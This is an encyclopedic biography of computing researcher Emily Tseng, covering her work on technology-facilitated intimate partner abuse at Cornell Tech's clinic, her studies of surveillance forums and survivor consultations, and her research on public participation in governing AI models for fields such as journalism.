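# Emily Tseng: career and research from Cornell's tech-abuse clinic to Microsoft Research and the University of Washington

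## Education, posts and awards

Emily Tseng is a computing researcher who studies how people use technology to harm one another and what can be done about it. Since spring 2026 she has been an assistant professor in the Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering (HCDE) at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she is launching a research group, the Sociotechnical Safety Lab. She was previously a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research. Her old staff profile there, *Emily Tseng*, still lists her as a postdoctoral researcher, but the Social Media Collective, her former group at Microsoft, now lists her among its past postdocs.

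Tseng calls her field digital safety, the study of how technology exposes people to harm and how to protect them. It draws on computer security and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Much of her research deals with intimate partner violence (IPV), meaning physical, sexual, psychological or financial abuse by a current or former partner. Within IPV, she studies technology-facilitated abuse (tech abuse), the use of phones, accounts, apps or connected devices to monitor, harass or control another person. Reports of tech abuse were rising when she entered the field. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, a US helpline, counted 21,812 reports in 2015 and 55,710 in 2018, according to testimony the law professor Thomas Kadri gave a House subcommittee in support of a law discussed below (Kadri (2022), *Written Testimony*).

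"Sociotechnical" in the lab's name means treating a technology and the people, organizations and rules around it as one system. For example, if a woman's former partner tracks her movements through a shared phone plan, her problem includes the tracking feature, the partner's name on the contract, and the phone company's rules about who may leave it.

### From Princeton to Cornell Tech

Tseng graduated from Princeton University in 2014 with a degree in ecology and evolutionary biology. She took pre-medical courses, ran the student newspaper and applied computational models to public health interventions. The epidemiology research won her department's top prize in mathematical modeling, Pistorius (2024) reported in *Shana Hirsch, Cayla Key, and Emily Tseng join the HCDE Faculty* when the University of Washington hired her. She also spent a summer as a reporter-producer at her local public radio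 station, and returned to this interest in her later work on AI for journalists.

Tseng's first job was at a Philadelphia startup developing diagnostic technology to widen access to PCR testing, a laboratory method that detects disease by copying genetic material. She worked on early product development and most other things. She recalled in an interview with Pistorius (2026), *Meet Emily Tseng, HCDE's newest faculty member*, boxing packages and biking them to the courier late in the morning, then pitching the technology to a multinational consulting firm in the afternoon. She later worked in health care consulting and taught at a coding boot camp. Her biographies give no dates for these jobs.

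She went to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, for a master's degree after noticing that the mathematics and data skills of her undergraduate years were turning into machine learning. There she came across human-computer interaction, which Princeton had not offered her, and stayed for a doctorate in information science. Her University of Washington and Microsoft profiles don't give the year of the doctorate or the title of the thesis. She was still finishing the degree on May 21, 2024, the date of Pistorius's announcement, and completed it later.

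Tseng's primary advisers were Nicola Dell and Deborah Estrin, according to her Rising Stars in EECS profile, *Emily Tseng*, written while she was a student. Dell is a computer and information scientist who designs technology for overlooked groups, mainly abuse survivors and home health care workers. The MacArthur Foundation lists her among its 2024 fellows in *Nicola Dell*. Dell and Thomas Ristenpart, a computer security researcher at Cornell Tech, belong to the research group that runs the Clinic to End Tech Abuse (CETA).

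The clinic, founded in 2018, gives abuse survivors free help with the security of their devices and accounts. Its volunteers train in detecting tech abuse and working with trauma survivors, and see clients through an arrangement with the New York City mayor's office on domestic and gender-based violence. Tseng was a researcher and practitioner there for six years. The University of Washington's profile, *Emily Tseng*, credits her with pioneering security services for more than 500 survivors. Pistorius used the same figure in 2024, after five years, but said more loosely that Tseng's work had "enabled" the services. The number is safer to read as survivors served through services her work enabled than as a count of people she advised herself.

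Judging by the publication record, Tseng's main collaborators were Dell and Ristenpart. As of February 2026, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Emily Tseng*, listed 16 full papers, besides preprints and shorter pieces in companion volumes. Dell co-wrote 12 of the 16 and Ristenpart nine. Estrin co-wrote none, whatever her part in supervising the thesis. Rosanna Bellini, who co-wrote five, was at Newcastle University when the collaboration began. She later led new research projects at the clinic and is now an assistant professor at New York University, as NYU reported in *Rosie Bellini sheds light on how digital technology contributes to intimate partner violence and stalking*. Diana Freed led the 2019 study of the clinic's consultations, which was Tseng's first paper on tech abuse.

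### Care work beyond the clinic

In those years Tseng described her subject as "data, privacy and power in computing infrastructures for care," and her work on care extended beyond domestic violence. Three of her papers concern home health aides, who look after ill or elderly people in their homes. The first, in 2019, examined technology in the home care of heart failure patients. *"We can learn. Why not?"*, presented in 2020 at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, examined how to design technologies that would make the aides' position more equal. Tseng was lead author, with Fabian Okeke, the physician-researcher Madeline Sterling and Dell. The third paper, which Joy Ming led in 2023, examined the aides' unseen work.

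*Burnout and the Quantified Workplace* (2022) is a study of resident physicians, who are doctors still in hospital training. It examines the tensions that arise when personal sensing, the use of data about a person's body and behavior to detect stress, enters the workplace. Daniel Adler led the study, with Tseng as second author and Tanzeem Choudhury as senior author, and it appeared at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. The problem resembles tech abuse, because data that could help an exhausted doctor could also help someone with power over that doctor, much as a location-sharing app can help a worried relative or a stalker.

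### Microsoft and the move to Seattle

Tseng interned at Google, in a year not given in her biographies, and with the Social Media Collective in 2022. The Collective is a small group of social scientists and humanists at Microsoft's research labs in New England and New York. Its permanent members are Nancy Baym, who studies personal relationships and online communities; Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation and the governance of platforms; and Mary L. Gray, who studies crowd labor and the ethics of data research. In Microsoft Research's *Social Media Collective*, they describe their job partly as pressing Microsoft on critical questions about technology, under a promise of academic freedom.

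She returned to the group as a postdoc after Cornell. Neither Microsoft nor the Collective gives the dates, but she was still a doctoral student in late May 2024 and a professor in Seattle by spring 2026. The postdoc therefore lasted about two years at most, which is the usual length at the Collective.

No official page lists a supervisor for Tseng at Microsoft. Judging by the papers, Gray was her closest colleague among the permanent members. They first published together in 2024, on how far communities can shape foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. Gray also co-authored a 2024 workshop proposal on the people who do AI red teaming, the deliberate testing of AI systems for harmful behavior. A CHI 2026 paper followed, by Gray, Tseng, Calvin Liang and Elizabeth Fetterolf, a former research assistant at the Collective. dblp does not list Baym or Gillespie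 among Tseng's co-authors.

Liang has collaborated with Tseng since 2021, when both were students. *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* (Tseng and Liang, 2026) is a study of people who ask chatbots for relationship advice. Harini Suresh and Meg Young worked with Tseng on both the foundation-model paper and a 2025 study of a language model for journalism.

One paper from Tseng's Microsoft years differs from her other work in studying her own discipline. Rock Yuren Pang led the review, published at CHI 2025, of how large language models had affected the research presented at CHI. Its seven authors included Tseng, Solon Barocas of Microsoft's New York laboratory, and Danielle Bragg. They carried out a systematic literature review, in which researchers search a body of publications by fixed rules and classify what they find.

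Pistorius announced in May 2024 that Tseng would start at the University of Washington in autumn 2025, but she arrived in spring 2026. Neither article explains the delay. In her first term she taught a doctoral seminar on digital safety. For autumn 2026 she planned a master's course on designing and engineering trust and safety, the industry's term for protecting users from abuse.

The University of Washington's *Diasporic Digital Safety* describes a student research group that was also on the autumn timetable. Amy Xiao, a doctoral student, runs it with Tseng as adviser. The group studies people in immigrant communities who end up giving others technical help, such as a student who teaches grandparents to spot AI-generated videos, or a long-time resident who translates medical information for visiting relatives. Students interview these helpers about their methods and difficulties. Unlike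 the technologists who helped people at CETA, these helpers have not been trained, and they may be the only people a family will ask.

### Awards and fellowships

Tseng's best-documented honors are for *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed online forums where people discuss how to spy on their partners. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2020 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, and third place in that year's Internet Defense Prize. Two of its eight authors, Rachel Greenstadt and Damon McCoy, declined the prize, according to the conference's page, which lists no reason.

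Her other paper awards are harder to confirm. In 2024 Pistorius credited Tseng with Best Paper Awards at CHI, CSCW and USENIX Security, without naming the papers. The research group at Cornell Tech lists a CHI 2022 Best Paper Award for *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence*, with Tseng as lead author. For CSCW, the group's publication list, *ipv research*, shows a 2019 honorable mention for the study of clinic consultations that Freed led. An honorable mention ranks below a Best Paper Award, so either the university overstated the award or a different paper won it. Both entries come from the researchers, not the conferences.

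The University of Washington's current profile also lists the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, often called Oakland, among the venues where her work has earned "best-paper accolades." As of February 2026, her only paper there is a 2024 review, written with Bellini and others, of how to do digital-safety research without endangering the people involved. If the profile is right, the honor must be for that paper.

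Tseng received three more awards as a student. She held a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship and a doctoral fellowship from the Digital Life Initiative, a Cornell Tech program, by October 2022, according to the University of Chicago's notice for a talk she gave, *Understanding and Mitigating Tech Abuse* (2022). The notice does not give the years she won them. Before May 2024, she was also selected for Rising Stars in EECS, a program for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science who are heading for academic careers.

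### The claim about US legislation

According to a biography on platform.coop, a website about cooperatively owned online platforms, Tseng's work at the clinic influenced US legislation. The biography doesn't name a law, but the most likely one is the *Safe Connections Act of 2022*, which deals with family phone plans.

An abuser who holds the contract for such a plan can read call records, can often see where each phone is, and can cut off a line. Before the Act, no federal law gave survivors a right to leave these plans, and Kadri told the subcommittee that phone companies often charged those who tried up to $350 a line. According to the White House's *Bills Signed* (2022), the Act requires a mobile company to separate a survivor's line, and the lines of anyone in the survivor's care, from the abuser's contract when the survivor asks.

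The clinic influenced this law. In August 2020 CETA joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several other organizations in a letter asking Congress for a right to leave family plans. Five senators introduced a bill the following January, and EFF (2021) described it as their response to the letter. Kadri, who is affiliated with the clinic, then advised the office of Brian Schatz, one of the five senators, on the wording for nearly two years, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *New Safe Connections Act explained by bill adviser* (2022). President Biden signed the Act on December 7, 2022.

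Tseng's own contribution is much less visible. Kadri's testimony cites two papers she co-wrote, the 2019 study of clinic consultations and the 2020 forum study. He used the forum study to make a side point, that abusers swap tips online and so may know a family plan's features better than their victims do. His main evidence about family plans, including the accounts of a clinic client and a social worker, came from a 2018 study by Freed and others that did not involve Tseng. Nothing in this record shows that she drafted, lobbied or testified. The claim is fair for the clinic she helped build, but it applies to Tseng only indirectly.

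Another bill is closer to her work at CETA. In June 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and two House members reintroduced a proposal to fund clinics of this kind, with up to 15 grants of as much as $2 million each. The U.S. Congress' *Tech Safety for Victims of Domestic Violence, Dating Violence, Sexual Assault, and Stalking Act* (2025) includes a finding that bringing trained technology experts into survivors' support networks has prevented abuse. CETA endorsed the bill, according to the announcement from Wyden's office, *Wyden, Dingell & Nunn Reintroduce Bill to Prevent Abusers From Targeting Survivors* (2025), and Kadri again spoke for the clinic. Neither the announcement nor the bill mentions Tseng.

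## Helping abuse survivors secure their devices

Security engineers usually design against a remote stranger who has to break in. An abusive partner lives, or used to live, in the same home, may know the passwords and can pick up the survivor's phone. Tseng argues that ordinary protections fail against such a person, so survivors need help from trained people as well as better products. In August 2026 she told Pistorius that designers have to "rethink every assumption behind authentication, fraud detection, even user-facing privacy settings."

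Authentication accepts a password or possession of a phone as proof of identity, and an abusive partner may have both. Fraud detection flags logins from unfamiliar devices or places, but a partner may log in from the family computer on the home network. Privacy settings are designed for account holders who chose them and can change them freely, but an abuser may have bought the phone, set it up and kept paying the bill, or may demand to see what is on it. Researchers call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary," someone who uses the ordinary user interface (the screens and menus) and needs no hacking skill.

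### What would-be abusers learn online

Survivors can describe the abuse they noticed, but they seldom know how the abuser learned to do it. For the 2020 forum study, Tseng and colleagues collected five public forums where people ask about such methods, with 18,937 threads by their count and more than 200,000 posts. Two of the forums, both on a site for cellphone advice, consisted mostly of advertising for spyware, software that secretly reports on how someone uses a device. In one of them, two accounts each took part in 95% of the threads. One kept posting the same advertisement and the other replied with messages like "Hi," apparently to push the product up in search results.

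The researchers set those two aside and read the other three, where people discuss a partner's suspected or actual affair. They withheld the forums' names to avoid advertising spyware. Forum A was about "investigative equipment," Forum B was about detecting infidelity, and Forum C was a Reddit community of about 80,000 subscribers that offered more general support. They drew 250 threads at random from each forum. A thread counted as relevant if someone in it meant to use technology to track or monitor a partner or otherwise invade their privacy.

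They then looked for escalation, in which a user makes a fairly harmless request and other users suggest ways to spy, or more severe ways to spy. In one Forum B thread, a user asked for advice about a troubled relationship. Within about an hour, another user urged full surveillance and kept suggesting methods as the first user told more of the story.

| Forum | Relevant threads in the sample of 250 | Relevant threads that escalated | Escalating threads as a share of the sample |
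|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% (about 195) | 32% (about 62) | 25% |
| B | 51% (about 128) | 38% (about 48) | 19% |
| C | 18% (about 45) | 35% (about 16) | 6% |

Roughly a third of threads that mentioned surveillance escalated, regardless of the forum's purpose. Forum C, the general support forum, was by far the largest, with 11,291 threads compared with 268 in Forum A. If the sampled rates hold, Forum C contains about 700 escalating threads and Forum A fewer than 70. That estimate is rough because it rests on about 16 threads, but it suggests that most of this advice appears where people seek emotional support rather than where they look for equipment.

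De-escalation, in which users talk someone out of spying, was much rarer, and the researchers found only a handful of cases. Some users warned that constant checking would harm both the person doing it and the relationship, others pointed to the legal risks, and a few described how the watched partner might feel.

Users recommended four kinds of methods: tools that require access to the partner's devices or belongings, tools that don't, coercion and deception, and hiring an investigator. Some of the more sophisticated advice came from people who said they worked in computer security. They may have believed they were helping someone in a bad relationship, but their instructions stayed online where anyone could find them.

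The percentages depend on human judgment. In trial rounds of 30 threads, all three coders agreed on relevance in 28 and on escalation in 25, then divided the remaining threads among themselves. The study covers only public English-language forums, and private groups may behave differently. The data date from October 2018 for Forum C and October 2019 for the others. The researchers could not know who carried out the advice. They passed their findings to the team at CETA, which began working them into its training and procedures.

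### A consultation at the clinic

CETA practices clinical computer security, in which a trained technologist works one-to-one with a survivor on their devices, accounts and worries. In *Is my phone hacked?*, Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019) analyzed 33 consultations with 31 survivors, 30 of them women, who brought 77 devices in total.

A caseworker, such as a social worker or lawyer, refers the survivor to the clinic, which calls survivors clients. In the study, two or three researchers met each client in a private room at one of New York's Family Justice Centers, which offer legal help, counseling and other services. One researcher talked with the client, another handled the technical checks, and a third, if present, took notes. Sessions lasted 30 minutes to two hours.

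The consultants first asked clients why they had come, and the answers were often vague. Fifteen clients reported odd behavior from their devices, such as static or echoes on calls, and seven said the abuser had "hacked" them. The consultants then used a questionnaire to cover common weak points, including passwords, shared phone plans and children's devices. They also drew a map of the people, devices and accounts in the client's life, because an abuser may reach the client through someone else. Twelve clients said their abusers had harassed or intimidated them through children, friends, coworkers or strangers.

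To investigate, the client and consultant then sat side by side and read through the lists of devices that had recently logged in to each account. Large platforms already offered these lists, but none of the clients had known about them. The consultants also connected phones to a laptop and scanned them for suspicious apps.

Finally, the consultants gave advice, the step that differed most from ordinary tech support. They explained the options, avoided recommending any, and left clients to make any changes themselves. Before clients changed anything, the consultants encouraged them to go through a safety plan with the caseworker, covering what the abuser would notice, what information he would lose, and how he might react. An abuser who suddenly loses access may turn to physical violence. Some clients chose to change nothing for the time being.

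The consultants found important vulnerabilities for 14 of the 31 clients. Eight had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and four had accounts in use on the abuser's device or a device that looked suspicious. The scanner flagged 60 apps. Ten were false alarms, 49 were apps the client recognized and wanted, and only one appeared to be the abuser's work.

Talking with clients can uncover problems that a scan misses. In one composite case, a client suspected spyware because the abuser kept getting back in after she changed her passwords. The scan found none. Her passwords were strong, but she stored them in files that synced to a cloud account the abuser could probably read. In two other cases, the consultants found no plausible explanation, which one client said "doesn't make my experience any less real."

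In most cases the researchers could not prove that the abuser was using the weakness they had found. They also sent no follow-up survey, to protect clients' privacy. The study is good evidence that consultants can find security problems survivors have missed, but it doesn't show whether those survivors were safer afterward. All but one of the clients had already left the abuser, so it also provides little evidence about helping someone who still lives with one.

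### Remote help, continuing care and control over data

CETA had seen 144 clients in person by March 2020, when the pandemic closed the Family Justice Centers. It held its first remote consultation on March 27, fifteen days after its last meeting in person. Tseng, Freed and colleagues (2021) studied 24 of these remote consultations, with 23 clients, in *A Digital Safety Dilemma*. They also held five focus groups with seven consultants, four of whom co-wrote the paper. The dilemma was that clients might have to seek help on devices they feared the abuser was watching.

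The clinic responded by asking whether each client had a safe place to call from and a device the abuser had never touched. Calls were audio only, and nobody used real names. These precautions slowed the work. Consultants could no longer run the scanner or see the screen, so clients read out their lists of apps and described their menus. A team that had once checked up to seven devices in a visit now checked about one device or account per call, and follow-up emails and guides added two or three hours of work per client. But clients did more of the checking themselves, and several consultants thought clients learned more that way. Remote help could also reach people whose jobs or children kept them from traveling to a center.

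Both the original service and the remote version relied on single, anonymous appointments. A client who came back would probably meet someone new and have to explain everything again. In *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence*, Tseng, Sabet and colleagues (2022) tested assigning each case to one lead consultant for eight months from December 2020. The consultant kept notes and stayed in touch by phone, text or email through lines that hid the consultant's identity. Caseworkers referred 107 clients. Consultants reached 72, and 62 agreed to take part in the research. The team also interviewed seven clinic volunteers, three of them co-authors, and 18 professionals who work with survivors.

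Clients could now drop out of contact for weeks and return when they had a safe way to talk. Of the 62 clients, 18 could safely use only phone or only email, and two could use neither. Consultants could build trust and bring in colleagues with other skills or languages. But they also felt permanently on call, and some clients mainly wanted emotional support, which the volunteers weren't trained to give. Cases had no obvious end, and the clinic's administrator pointed out that a consultant who spends four months on one client is not helping ten others.

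In the 2022 paper, Tseng and colleagues also explained why success is hard to measure. Consultants rarely learn what they missed. Survivors are hard to reach for surveys, and they tend to thank the consultant whether or not the session helped. Goals also differed, with clients asking for peace of mind, caseworkers hoping clients would feel more in control, and consultants aiming to give prompt and accurate advice. Tseng and colleagues argued for judging the service mainly through qualitative research from the survivor's point of view. That is a reasonable way to understand care, but a funder choosing between a clinic and another service would still want to know whether the abuse stopped.

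Case notes could help researchers and lawmakers, but they could also harm the survivor. For *Data Stewardship in Clinical Computer Security*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 CETA consultants and nine other professionals, then ran design sessions with seven consultants and seven clients. Staff worried that an abuser's lawyers might subpoena the files, or that a request for records might really come from the abuser. They also doubted that clients took in the consent form, which clients had to get through before receiving help.

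Participants in the design sessions considered two remedies. "Open records" lets clients see and edit what the clinic holds about them, and "dynamic consent" lets them decide who receives their data and change their minds later. Participants liked the control but did not want to vet every researcher's request, and they still saw a role for a trusted party in looking after the data. The right to decide can easily become another chore for survivors, so a useful design would probably have the clinic vet requests and let clients veto them.

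### Reach against fit

The main alternative to Tseng's emphasis is to focus on safer products, duties for platforms and better laws. A clinic helps one person at a time, while a better default setting reaches everyone who uses the product, including people who still live with an abuser and people who have never heard of tech abuse.

CETA's findings support this argument. The most common weakness in the 2019 study was in online accounts, many of them run by a few large companies, and the lists that exposed suspicious logins already existed. Freed and colleagues proposed making these lists easier to find, sending regular reminders when location sharing is on, and showing users in a single view who can see what. They also suggested letting people report a breakup to a platform, as they would a lost bank card, and receive a guided list of things to disconnect.

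Four clients in that study were still on a phone plan with the abuser or the abuser's family. A consultant could explain the risk but could not make the phone company release the line. The Safe Connections Act can require the company to do so.

To limit the supply of advice and spyware, Tseng and colleagues also suggested that forum moderators ban posts that escalate, and that banks and payment processors stop serving companies that market spyware for use on partners. Moderation was hard to automate at the time. A search for five obvious words, such as "spy" and "track," scored 0.62 at identifying relevant threads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Today's language models would very likely do better.

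Tseng described clinics to Pistorius as "a really nice complement to technical and policy solutions," and the consultations show what they add. A reminder about location sharing is useless or even harmful if the abuser reads the inbox it goes to. Sending a reset code to a phone is sensible security, but it locked out a client who had changed her number to escape. Another client learned that the abuser could get into her cloud account through her child's tablet, but she declined to open a new one because she would lose hundreds of dollars' worth of music. A third had tried to get rid of a phone that the abuser had given their child, but a court had ruled that the child could keep it. No default setting suits all of these clients, but a consultant can ask each of them what the abuser is likely to do next.

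Clinics fit help to a survivor's circumstances better than product and legal changes do, but they reach far fewer survivors. By the University of Washington's figure, CETA helped more than 500 survivors over six years, an average of a little over 80 a year. By 2023 it was seeing four to six clients a week, though some of those were presumably returning. The bill now before Congress would fund up to 15 clinics, which at CETA's average rate would together help about 1,250 people a year. The national hotline counted more than 40 times that many reports of tech abuse in 2018. Paid staff could raise the rate, but not by enough to close the gap.

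The clinic model has spread somewhat. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) lists clinics in New York, Madison and Seattle, and a center in Berkeley whose clinic, according to Freed and colleagues, helps people under digital attack by governments. The paper credits these clinics with "proven efficacy," a stronger claim than CETA's studies from 2019 to 2022 can support, because none measured whether abuse declined. It also names three obstacles to growth: few appointments, expensive expert staff, and long distances for rural residents. Remote calls avoid the travel but take more staff time per device. Continuing care suits survivors better but uses even more of the scarce appointments.

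The most promising way to help more survivors is to reserve technologists for the cases that need them. CETA's administrator estimated in the 2022 study that only 20 to 25% of cases needed specialized help. In 2019 the researchers judged that about half of the referrals caseworkers marked urgent needed a technologist quickly. Freed and colleagues therefore proposed two tiers, in which caseworkers learn to screen for tech abuse and refer the harder cases. The guides consultants wrote during the pandemic could support the first tier, and some clients had already worked through them before asking for a second opinion.

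Other forms of help need no appointment. *Shortchanged* (2024), a study of financial abuse by partners, points to customer support agents at computer security companies, who may hear from survivors during or just after an attack. The 2025 paper on evidence gathering explores software that would run on the phone and recognize who is using it and what they are doing. This could help because clients often asked CETA for proof to take to court, which the volunteers lacked the tools and training to provide.

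Researchers are also examining advice from chatbots and websites, in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) and *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026). Safety planning exists to prevent the danger named in the second title. "Delete the tracking app" is technically correct advice, but it can put a survivor at risk if nobody has considered how the abuser will respond.

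## Who gets a say in how AI models are built

CETA's consultants leave decisions to survivors, who know best how an abuser will react. Tseng's work on AI is based on a similar idea, that people who live with a technology know things about it that its makers don't. She argues that people affected by AI should share control over it, and that they can do so more effectively at the level of a field such as journalism or medicine than by trying to shape a general-purpose model directly.

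Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Foundation models have so many uses that a hospital, a newspaper and a bank may all build on the same one, and a single fault in it can affect all three.

### The participatory ceiling

In participatory AI, the people a system affects help decide what developers build and how. To judge how far existing efforts go, Suresh and her co-authors used a scale by Fernando Delgado and others, which has four modes:

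- **Consultation:** developers ask people for their preferences.
- **Inclusion:** people deliberate over particular design choices.
- **Collaboration:** people help create the options.
- **Ownership:** people shape the whole process.

The researchers applied the scale separately to an effort's goal, who takes part, how they take part, and the stakes, meaning what participants can change. An effort can therefore rank higher on some of these than on others.

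Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of improving a model's answers, ranked lowest. Raters, usually crowd workers or contractors, compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its predictions to train the main model. This is consultation in every respect, because the developer decides what makes a good answer and the raters only choose between two answers.

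Anthropic's public vote ranked somewhat higher. In 2023 the company asked about 1,000 US adults, chosen to represent the population, to vote on principles for a model or propose their own. It then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. Suresh and colleagues classed the vote's goal and choice of participants as inclusion, but its form and stakes as consultation. Voters had no say over the model's other training data, its uses or its release. Anthropic also dropped principles that divided voters, such as whether to put individual or collective good first. This made the rules easier to write, but it left out the questions where a public decision would have mattered most.

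AI red teaming also falls between consultation and inclusion. Companies recruit outside experts to look for harmful behavior, which becomes inclusion when those experts discuss their findings with the developers. The stakes remain at consultation because the company decides what to fix.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the participatory ceiling. One of the two reasons they give for it is that developers have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders, they have long denied legal liability for what people do with their products, and a community advisory board might criticize them in public.

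The other reason is that a model meant for every use has no particular community. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher asked whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more in a language model. The teacher can answer, but knows far more about how an AI tutor would affect a particular classroom.

Changing who owns the model would address only the first problem, because a government or an open-source project would still have to build for everyone, as Suresh and colleagues point out. But their second reason is weaker than the word "ceiling" suggests. It explains why the public may give vague advice about a general model, but a company could still bind itself to follow that advice. The evidence for the ceiling is a hand-picked set of early efforts, nearly all of which stopped at consultation or inclusion. These efforts show what developers had offered by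 2024 but can't establish what they could offer.

### A subfloor for each field

The proposed remedy has three layers, named with terms from carpentry. The foundation layer is the general model. Above it, the subfloor layer holds the shared data, adapted models, norms and governance for one field. Nonprofits, local governments, advocacy groups or unions would own most of the subfloor. The surface layer is a single application in a particular place, such as one clinic's chatbot.

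Suresh and colleagues work through the example of software that transcribes a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The software may transcribe some accents and dialects incorrectly, which could put a wrong symptom in the patient's record.

The developer at the foundation layer supplies general speech and language processing and is supposed to respond to demands from those working at the layers above. It is poorly placed to work out how dialect, race and medical history combine to produce errors in care.

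At the subfloor, patient organizations pool recordings from their communities. One group might collect examples of African American Language and ask Black midwives which mistakes would be most dangerous in maternal care. Another might contribute recordings of the accents and idioms of an Asian American immigrant community and identify risks in mental health care. Together they fine-tune a shared transcription model, training it further on their data, and regularly audit it for the risks each group has named.

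At the surface, patients and staff at one clinic decide whether they want the tool. If they do, they test it on the clinic's own patients, let people opt out, and make sure doctor and patient can check the notes before they go into the record. The clinic benefits from the shared audits without having to collect data on every dialect itself.

This clinic is hypothetical, as are the paper's other two cases, on journalists' copyright and on fraud detection by banks. The researchers discussed each case with an expert in the field. The banking case also shows that a subfloor may give the public little power. Cardholders would report unfairly declined payments to working groups, perhaps organized around the card industry's existing security council, and the groups would issue guidance for the firms to interpret. That looks like inclusion on the paper's scale, with the banks in place of the AI company.

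### Testing the idea with journalists

Tseng and Young then led a study of what a subfloor for journalism would need. *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (Tseng, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and questions the control that companies such as Microsoft, where Tseng then worked, have over newsroom AI. The team included Aimee Rinehart of the Associated Press and began the project with a product manager at a national news organization. They planned to build a working demonstration from newsrooms' data, but decided they first needed to understand why newsrooms would or wouldn't join.

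Tseng and her colleagues interviewed 20 people from newspapers, broadcasters, online outlets and groups that support journalism. Each person saw an invitation to join a fictional "Newsroom Tooling Alliance" and a one-page plan for a language model under journalists' control. The interviewers explained that the alliance did not exist and asked what was wrong with the plan.

The interviewees mostly wanted help with routine work, such as searching archives and municipal records, cleaning data and flagging claims to fact-check. One had used a language model to write code in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken an afternoon. They hoped to spend the time saved on finding sources and attending civic meetings, and many objected to AI that wrote whole stories.

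They also wanted bargaining power. Several compared AI companies to Facebook, which had sent newsrooms free traffic for years and then changed course. The owner of one media group told the researchers, "I have no bargaining power. I live at the pleasure of the platform."

They disagreed most about money. Large publishers could sell their archives to OpenAI, while small outlets expected no such offer. One interviewee asked whether an alliance could match what OpenAI would pay, because commercial pressure might otherwise push a newsroom toward OpenAI. The interviewees also disagreed about which uses to allow, and asked whether large members should get more votes and what role freelancers would have. An editor at a unionized newsroom warned that a badly designed alliance could set workers against one another.

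Tseng and colleagues responded with a more detailed plan, in which the alliance became a cooperative of news organizations. Members would choose what material to contribute and could withdraw it later. Staff data scientists would fine-tune the most transparent open model available, or perhaps try building one from scratch. Members would vote on the model's uses, check its output for errors and bias, and pay for their own usage at cost. A steering committee would represent large publishers, small outlets and freelancers. Members could still sign separate deals with AI companies.

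The interviews shaped these terms, but the central idea came from the researchers, whose invitation already described pooled data, a shared model, billing at cost and a steering committee. The interviewees also had more authority than "journalist-controlled" might suggest. Only two of the 20 had the title of reporter, and most of the others were editors, executives, owners or product managers. The study is good evidence of the conditions newsroom leaders would set, but weaker evidence that reporters want to run a language model.

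The plan's finances are also incomplete. Members would receive a share of revenue in proportion to the data they contributed, but if they pay only what the service costs, their fees would leave nothing to share. The money would have to come from licensing the archive or selling tools to outsiders, which the researchers postpone. Grants would cover the cost of taking in data, but the researchers don't estimate the cost of staff or computing.

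### From a shared model to a shared interface

In *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism?*, Iyer (2025) wondered whether the alliance would remain a "design fiction," and so far it has. On April 30, 2026, Tseng, Suresh, Rinehart and Marianne Aubin Le Quéré brought together about 40 journalists, researchers, technologists and organizers to discuss next steps. According to Brown University's *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms*, participants were drawn to something more modest than a model of their own, and discussed LibreChat, an open-source chat interface that a newsroom can connect to its archive and give its own instructions.

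LibreChat already exists and would be much cheaper to adopt than a new model. But it is an interface, and the model behind it may still belong to an AI company. A newsroom that used it would control the instructions and the archive, but not necessarily how the model learned to write or summarize. The organizers now treat newsroom-owned models as a longer-term possibility that requires stronger organizations first.

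Unions have made more concrete progress. Jon Schleuss, president of the media workers' union NewsGuild, told the workshop that the union had secured AI provisions in 67 collective agreements. Some allow AI to assist journalists but not to generate original work. These contracts are enforceable, and they predate any alliance. However, they bind only the employers who signed them, so they don't restrict how AI companies train their models.

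Tseng is also working with reporter-producers at KUOW, Seattle's public radio station, on what they want AI to do and which guardrails make sense. She told Pistorius that the project raises the question of how to weigh users' experience against expert knowledge of technology safety. She described the work as ongoing and did not mention a finished tool. As of the latest accounts, the project has produced interviews, a proposal, a workshop and a partnership, but no shared model.

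### Asking the public about the model everyone uses

If an AI company asks the public how a model should behave and then changes it, the change reaches everyone who uses the model, including many people who don't belong to any organized field. A newsroom cooperative can't make a change that broad. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home gets the developer's default behavior, even if a hospital or newspaper has carefully adapted its own version.

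A public vote need not make a model worse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the model from Anthropic's 2023 experiment as performing as well as the company's own version, or even better. It also notes that majority rule has a drawback, because the winning principles govern the model even for people who voted against them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

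The same participants had also written and rated criteria for good answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. When the researchers used the criteria to score new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria, so outsiders can examine the kind of disagreement that Anthropic had set aside. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often favors the dominant views.

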